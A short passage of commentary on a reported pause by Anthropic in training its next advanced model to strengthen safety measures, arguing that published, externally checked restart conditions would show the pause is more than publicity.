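Anthropic may soon provide a test. Shortly before Sanders's speech, Amodei announced what Common Dreams described as a halt to developing Anthropic's most advanced models. *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, in International Business Times, described it as a delay in training the company's next model while it strengthened its safety measures. A short delay would be easy to explain as ordinary caution or good publicity. Those explanations would be much less plausible if Anthropic published its conditions for restarting, let outsiders check them, and kept waiting while it lost customers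 to a competitor.
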